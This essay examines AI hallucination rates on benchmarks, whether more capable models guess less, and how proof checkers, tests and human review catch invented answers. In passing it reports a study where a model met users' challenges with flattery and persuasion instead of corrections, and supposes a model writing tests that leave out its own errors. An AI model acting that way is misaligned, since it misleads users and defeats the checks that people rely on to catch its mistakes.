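| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | at most about 55% |
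| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |

The last figure comes from the October revision, which dropped questions that had become too easy. That lowered most models' net scores, but it should affect the hallucination rate less, since questions a model gets right don't count towards it. The models also ran with different settings for how long they reason, so small differences in the table mean little.

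OpenAI's hallucination rate didn't fall for about a year, and if anything it rose, while general capability grew quickly over much the same period. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test written to be hard for AI and to favour human experts. GPT-5.5 topped several rankings in April 2026, as *OpenAI’s latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reported, despite hallucinating more than its peers. Google's record before 2026 was similar. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro took first place overall with the same 88% hallucination rate as its predecessor.

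In April 2025, OpenAI reported that o3, its new reasoning model, hallucinated more than the older o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. o3's rate was about 33%, according to The Day After AI, and the smaller o4-mini did worse. Yona and colleagues cite several later studies in which longer reasoning made models more likely to hallucinate and less likely to abstain. They think this happens because training rewards a model for completing its line of reasoning, even when it should give up.

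Hallucination at these rates therefore did not prevent OpenAI and Google from building better models. But the evidence comes from questions that models had to answer from memory. A model that learned to look things up could make far fewer errors in its actual work while its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience stayed at 88%.

### Do the most capable models hallucinate least?

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that both models scored 53 on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines tests of office work, coding, science and knowledge. Sol scored 47. Fable 5.1, made by Anthropic, was the most accurate model on AA-Omniscience that month, answering 67% of the questions correctly, with a net score of 43. It must therefore have answered about 24% of the questions wrongly, giving it a hallucination rate of about 73%,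 compared with 51% for Astra. Fable 5.1 was thus considerably more likely to guess than Astra, although the two models tied on the Intelligence Index.

MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A model that small can't answer many expert questions correctly, so it presumably declines nearly all of them.

Results on the October revision also show little connection between knowledge and restraint. Some of the figures are calculated, and where the company's summary doesn't give enough to work out an exact value, the table gives a limit:

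| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | at most 66% | at most about 18% | at most about 55% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | under 50% | 2% to 4% | 4% |

Fable 5.1 suits someone who wants the most right answers. Someone who can't check the answers might prefer Gemini 4 Argon, which answers at most one in 25 questions wrongly but leaves at least half without a full answer. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, because it combines fairly wide knowledge with a low rate of guessing.

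Other tests fit the idea that better models hallucinate less. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, summarises Anthropic's results on questions with false premises, such as one about Napoleon's South African campaign. Claude Mythos Preview rejected the premise 80% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 76%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 57%. Recognising that Napoleon never fought in South Africa takes knowledge as well as restraint, which may be why the larger models did better.

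The capability scores also have problems. OpenAI's announcement quotes an older version of the Intelligence Index, on which Astra beat Sol by only 0.3 points and trailed Fable 5.1 by 4.5. The index also partly measures hallucination, because it includes AA-Omniscience. Version 5.0 gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to not hallucinating, according to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*. A model that guessed at every question would therefore lose at most five points out of 100 for doing so, similar to the four it would lose on the AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues.

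### Knowing more and declining more often

A model can make fewer false statements because it knows more answers or because it declines when it doesn't know. In the SimpleQA results that Kalai and colleagues published, gpt-5-thinking-mini makes fewer false statements than o4-mini almost entirely because it declines more often. By Artificial Analysis' formula, the hallucination rate would be 99% for o4-mini and 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

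Astra improved in both ways. Artificial Analysis reports that its accuracy was 4 points higher than Sol's while its hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%. Suppose Sol got 55% of the questions right and Astra 59%. (These two figures are only an illustration.) The change then breaks down like this:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | 55% | 41% |
| Sol with Astra's knowledge but its own readiness to guess | 59% | 38% |
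| Astra | 59% | 21% |

About 4 points of the drop in wrong answers came from extra knowledge, and about 17 came from guessing less. The split is similar if Sol's true accuracy was 50% or 60%, so at least four fifths of the improvement came from guessing less.

This counts against the view of Yona and colleagues, who argued in May 2026 that most gains had come from expanding models' knowledge rather than from making models better at recognising its limits. They had good evidence at the time. On SimpleQA Verified, a corrected version of SimpleQA, no model combined many right answers with few wrong ones. Most leading models rarely declined to answer and made many errors, while the models that made few errors declined so often that they also gave fewer right answers.

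Gemini 4 Carbon comes closer to that combination on AA-Omniscience, with about 59% right and 5% wrong. If it could answer about as many questions correctly as Fable 5.1, then it loses roughly 13% of those correct answers by declining. Yona and colleagues estimated a loss of about 28% for a hypothetical model that was good at recognising its errors by the standards of published research, and that model started with fewer errors to remove. So Google may have made real progress in getting a model to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. But Carbon's loss would be smaller if it could answer fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.1, and larger if it could answer more.

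A lower hallucination rate doesn't guarantee fewer harmful errors. In Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (May 2026), Dan Klein, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of an AI company, compares the remaining hallucinations to the underwater part of an iceberg. Obvious inventions have become rarer, but plausible citations and mostly correct summaries get past readers, who also check less as they come to trust the tools. Suppose a model used to make 10 errors in a long report and a reader caught 8. If a newer model makes 5 errors and a more trusting reader catches only 2, then 3 errors survive instead of 2. Expertise is evidently not much protection, since Axios mentions an AI reporter who lost his job after publishing quotes that an AI had made up.

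### A prediction from 2024

At a London conference in April 2024, Raza Habib, co-founder of a company that helps businesses work with language models, called hallucination "obviously solvable" and said it would be solved "within a year". *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says* (Royle, 2024) reports his reasoning that a model's confidence matches its accuracy surprisingly well until developers train it on human preferences, which spoils the match. Since the model already has the knowledge, he thought developers only had to preserve it.

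Habib's one-year timeline ended in the same month that OpenAI reported that o3 hallucinated more than o1. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience that November, only three of the models tested gave more right answers than wrong ones. Among the leading models, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, at 28%, and GPT-5's rate was more than three times as high.

Habib's premise was sound, since OpenAI's own measurements of GPT-4 show the same loss of calibration. But calibration doesn't guarantee discrimination, and he didn't account for rankings that reward guessing. Astra's results suggest that he was wrong about the date, but not necessarily about whether developers could make large improvements.

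Habib's second claim has held up better. He thought AI could be useful without anyone solving hallucination, because people are used to software that tolerates faults. A search engine, for example, returns a ranked list of links and leaves the user to judge them. He also wanted models to act as "conjecture machines" that propose strange new ideas for something else to filter. Models have since become much more useful to many people, though they still hallucinate. But Habib's claim was about usefulness, which is a far lower bar than a second industrial revolution.

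### Could hallucination become a limit later?

Language models have improved a lot while still making things up, so eliminating hallucination was not a prerequisite for that improvement. This doesn't settle whether hallucination must be eliminated before AI becomes powerful, because people still disagree about whether any existing system counts as powerful AI. A fault can also not slow progress for years and then become the main obstacle to it.

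Suppose a job takes a person 10 hours of work and another hour to check the facts. AI speeds up the work, but because it still invents facts, the checking takes as long as before:

| Time for the work | Time for checking | Total | Share spent on checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 1 hour | 11 hours | 9% |
| 5 hours | 1 hour | 6 hours | 17% |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 2 hours | 50% |
| 6 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour 6 minutes | 91% |

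In the early rows, hallucination hardly seems to matter because better models keep reducing the total time. By the last row, even an infinitely fast model would save only another six minutes, and larger savings would require more reliable output or quicker checking. Axios reports that double-checking can already take as much time as AI tools save, so some kinds of work may have reached the lower rows.

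The example assumes that every job needs an hour of human checking, which is far more than some work needs and may be too little for a legal case, where a single false citation can do serious harm. Still, it shows why we can't conclude from the past year's trend that hallucination will never matter.

The recent falls in the hallucination rate also make the future harder to predict. If the rate continues to decline as quickly as it did between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Carbon, hallucination may never hold AI back. OpenAI's rates stayed high through several generations of better models and then dropped, mostly because the model guessed less. That looks more like the result of a change in how developers train models than an automatic result of greater capability, though supporters of the by-product claim might count the recent falls in their favour.

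### Dangerous abilities can arrive first

In September 2026, Astra became the first model OpenAI classified at the Critical level for cybersecurity under the framework the company uses to decide which safeguards a model needs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI reports that the model found and exploited two previously unknown vulnerabilities during one evaluation.

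When the same model didn't give the right answer on AA-Omniscience, it still gave a wrong one half the time. The two results are compatible because an attacker can try an exploit and see whether it works, and failed attempts may have little consequence. Hendrycks and colleagues had allowed for this when they wrote that an AI able to carry out complex cyberattacks might come before AGI.

The Critical label is OpenAI's own judgement of what Astra can do without the safeguards on the public version, which refuses advanced requests such as writing a working demonstration of an exploit. Even so, the case is a reason not to treat hallucination as a safety margin, because a company that waited for its models to stop inventing facts before preparing for dangerous ones would have prepared too late for Astra.

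## Where can checking make up for invented answers?

Anyone with a way to reject wrong answers can use an AI that is usually wrong. For example, an attacker can test each exploit it produces. A model that is right one time in ten needs ten attempts on average, which may cost very little.

How good the verifier has to be depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a share p of the model's answers are right, and the verifier accepts all of those but also lets through a share f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is

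p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

If the model is right 10% of the time and the verifier lets through 1% of wrong answers, about 92% of accepted answers are right. If the model is right only once in a thousand attempts, that falls to 9%. To restore 92%, the verifier could let through only about one in 11,000 wrong answers. A check that works well on routine questions may therefore be nearly useless for discoveries the model rarely gets right.

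### Mathematics

Mathematics comes closest to having a perfect verifier. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, the user writes a theorem as a formal statement and supplies a proof. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. Suppose a model has to show that 91 isn't prime. It may take many attempts to find the factors 7 and 13, but the kernel only has to confirm that their product is 91. If the model proposes 7 and 14, the kernel rejects the proof. Lecture notes on Lean from MIT describe everything outside the kernel, including code written by language models, as "untrusted search".

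The most striking example so far is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function closely tied to how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with the company's model Claude. Maier points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it came without a paper. Alpöge instead published 17 million lines of Lean code, far more than anyone could check by hand. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he doesn't yet understand all the arguments himself.

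A day later, the communities around Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers had accepted it. One checker took about 3 minutes and another about 28, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Any false claims Claude made during the six weeks of work don't count against the theorem, because the checkers would have rejected a proof that relied on them.

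### What a proof checker can't check

Lean can't check whether a formal statement expresses what its author meant. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement that isn't the Riemann hypothesis, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it. A user can also add a false axiom or skip a step with the keyword "sorry", but a simple command reveals both. Alpöge used Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had already vetted, and two tools confirmed that he had proved exactly that statement. For most new theorems, someone still has to read the formal statement and decide whether it is the right one.

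In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, exists as rigorous mathematics. Proving this is part of another famous prize problem. Peter Woit, a harsh critic of the announcement, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the Lean code released later proves only a weak form of existence, which the problem's official description excludes unless the proof also establishes further properties. He could be right even if every step of the proof is valid, because his objection is about what the code proves.

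A Lean proof of a theorem also doesn't show that a written proof of the same theorem is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof incorrectly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, the expression equals 1 but this product equals −1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted it might conclude that the original argument was sound.

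Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. In one, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. They don't claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. The mismatch hardly matters to anyone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's stronger bound still has to check that bound.

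### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

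For those results, people mostly just need to confirm that the formal statements match the claims. The others need human readers to check them, and problems appeared quickly. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated the argument in one, and the other two relied on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

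These 17 manuscripts are only 2.4% of the total, but that isn't an error rate, because experts can't have read more than a fraction of the rest so soon. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain possibly serious errors. He is mainly concerned about the results without a Lean proof. An earlier test supports his caution. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems set by mathematicians. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after expert feedback, OpenAI considered at least five of the attempts likely to be correct. Another that it had been confident about turned out to be wrong.

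Checking a proof can take much longer than generating it. OpenAI's model used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing per result on average. A proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, one of the best-known results in the October release, was still unverified in late November. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article, quotes the number theorist Dongryul Kim, who said the result had simplified his own work but that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. If the proof is wrong, he may have to redo that work.

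### Code

Programmers can also check a model's code easily by running it. Willison argues that hallucinations in code are the least dangerous mistakes language models make. The typical example is a function or a whole software library that doesn't exist. A program that calls a missing function usually stops with an error message, which a coding agent can read and act on without a person's help.

Some developers have added the commands that models invented. Steve Yegge, who wrote a tool called Beads for coding agents, watched which commands the agents tried and added the missing ones until nearly every guess worked. He could do this because a programmer can decide what a command does. The same fix does not work for invented legal citations, because nobody can create a precedent after a lawyer has cited it.

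The check is weaker for code that runs but does the wrong thing. Suppose a model writes a function that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. Tests for 2023, 2024 and 2028 will all pass, but the function is wrong about 2100. A test for 2100 would catch the error, but only if someone thought to include it. If the same model writes the tests, it may leave out the cases it gets wrong, much as a majority vote among copies of one model can choose a wrong answer when the copies share an error.

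Compilers and tests are good at catching invented names, but they offer less protection when the model misunderstands what the user wanted. An invented library can also be dangerous if an attacker has registered its name and uploaded malicious code, because it may then install without any error.

### Research

In AI research, an agent can measure within hours whether a change makes a program run faster or a small model score higher. It takes longer to find out whether the change will help a much larger model, or whether an experiment supports the conclusion drawn from it.

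In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and researchers may judge rival answers to their own questions harshly. Still, the agents did better at the engineering, where a computer quickly reveals mistakes, than at the work that requires an expert's judgement.

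This matters for whether AI could soon improve itself without human help. Agents could plausibly speed up the parts of AI research where results can be measured quickly and reliably, even if they make false claims about everything else. But if progress also depends on choosing good questions and interpreting ambiguous results, invented findings would take up experts' time, or mislead later experiments if no expert checked them.

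Experiments can't filter an unlimited supply of bad ideas either. Suppose 1% of a model's hypotheses are true, and an experiment supports all of those and 5% of the false ones. By the formula for verifiers, only about 17% of the supported hypotheses are true. Repeating the experiment on the supported hypotheses would raise this to about 80%, if the two experiments err independently. It would also take more time and money, though less if the model's hypotheses were better to begin with.

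### Law, medicine and journalism

In these fields, the errors that make the news are often the easiest to catch. A lawyer can check in a minute or so whether a cited case exists. It takes longer to read the ruling and decide whether it supports her argument. To find out whether the model left out an important precedent, she may have to repeat the search herself. Willison makes the same point about AI research tools that browse the web, where checking the references catches most hallucinations but doesn't reveal what the tool missed.

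Search and retrieval make a model less likely to invent a court case, but it can still misread a real one. Stanford researchers found that commercial legal research tools still hallucinated even though they retrieved documents before answering. Models have improved a lot since then, so the study is better evidence of what kinds of errors remain despite retrieval than of how common they are today.

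Many people don't make even the one-minute check. Damien Charlotin keeps a database of legal decisions confirming that someone submitted AI-generated falsehoods to a court. Willison noted that it listed 116 cases on 25 May 2025 and 168 by 3 July. In one, false citations got past both a lawyer and an American trial judge, who issued an order based on non-existent rulings before an appeals court intervened. In October 2025, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford found that most of the American cases involved people representing themselves. Such people are often least able to afford a professional check, and they may not know they need one.

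Journalists have made similar mistakes. In May 2026, the New York Times corrected an article that quoted the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre as calling politicians who switched parties turncoats. The quotation was an AI tool's summary of his views, which the tool had presented as his own words. He didn't use the word "turncoats" in the speech that the corrected article quotes. The reporter could have compared the quotation with the speech, and the editors wrote that the reporter should have checked it.

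Medical notes are harder to check because the source is usually a conversation. Axios describes a study from the Yale School of Medicine in which first-year medical students used AI-generated drafts to revise notes they had already written. The quality of their notes generally held up, although the drafts often omitted important details, such as how long a symptom had lasted. These students could check the drafts against their own notes, but a busy doctor who uses AI to avoid writing notes has none to check against. A colleague who reads the notes a month later can't know what the patient said.

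### When is a 10% error rate worth accepting?

Suppose a professional takes 60 minutes to answer a question. A model answers at once but is wrong 10% of the time. She can check its answer in 10 minutes, which catches 90% of the errors, and she then answers those questions herself. If an error that nobody catches costs L minutes to put right, she saves on average, per question,

without checking: 60 − 0.1 × L

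with checking: 60 − 10 − 0.09 × 60 − 0.01 × L = 44.6 − 0.01 × L

If she loses less than about 3 hours to each missed error, she should use the answers unchecked. Between 3 and 74 hours, she should check them. Above 74 hours, the remaining 1% of errors takes up more time than the model saves, so she should do the work herself. The first row of the table gives these results, and the other two rows show what happens if the check is careless or slow.

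| Check | Best to use answers unchecked | Best to check them | Best to work without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes, catches 90% | Loss under 3 hours | 3 to 74 hours | Over 74 hours |
| 10 minutes, catches 50% | Loss under 4 hours | 4 to 16 hours | Over 16 hours |
| 50 minutes, catches 90% | Loss under 10 hours | Never | Over 10 hours |

The slow check is never the best choice, because it takes almost as long as doing the work. A 10% error rate is then acceptable only where mistakes do little harm.

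These figures assume the professional never makes a mistake when she works alone. If she also gets 1% of answers wrong, the limit in the first row rises from 74 hours to more than 800, because the checked answers contain hardly more errors than her own would. But she would need to know the error rate for her own kind of question, which developers rarely publish. Some losses, such as a patient's death, are also hard to express in hours of work.

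A company has little reason to pay for checks if it saves the 60 minutes while its customers bear the losses from errors. In a June 2026 commentary on a German ruling that made Google liable for errors in its AI overviews, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company would then have to count its customers' losses when deciding whether to pay for checks.

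### Slow checks and careless checkers

In strategy, management and long-range science, checking an answer may take years. If a model advises a company to build a factory, the company may not know for a decade whether this was wise, and it will never see what would have happened otherwise. So it can't generate a hundred strategies and keep the one that works.

Checking the facts in such advice doesn't settle whether the advice is good. In 2025, the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund the Australian government part of its fee for a $440,000 report, after admitting that it had used generative AI to help write it. The corrected version replaced faulty references and changed the summary of a court case, but Deloitte said the findings and recommendations were unaffected. The recommendations may well be sound, but a reader can't confirm that by looking them up in a library catalogue, as they could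 with a reference.

This is a serious objection to relying on verifiers everywhere, but it applies to people too. Executives and ministers also make decisions that nobody can test in advance, and economies have grown regardless. An AI adviser could therefore do without a verifier if it were about as reliable as human advisers, but that reliability would have to come from the model itself. A low rate of hallucination matters more here than in mathematics, where Lean can reject a million bad proofs with little computation.

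The other difficulty is that people may stop checking as systems improve, and to some extent they should. If the error rate in the example fell from 10% to 1%, the professional should skip the 10-minute check whenever a missed error would waste less than about 20 hours, up from 3 hours before. The danger is that she stops checking because the answers read well or because she hasn't noticed an error lately, and then skips the check on a question where an error would be disastrous.

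Recent studies suggest that checking fails for ordinary reasons. A March 2026 paper mentioned by Axios found that service workers failed to validate AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. In a Harvard study, when consultants at Boston Consulting Group challenged answers they believed were wrong, the model responded with persuasion, including flattery, instead of corrections. A professional who asks the model whether it is sure has not checked the answer, because the reply comes from the same source as the mistake.

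Employers could measure how well their staff check answers by planting known errors in some of them, as Li and colleagues did to test their story checker. This would show whether a reviewer catches 90% of errors or 50%, a difference that in the example lowers the largest acceptable loss from 74 hours to 16. The method works only for errors that someone already knows how to recognise, so it would be more useful to a law firm checking citations than to a board choosing a strategy.
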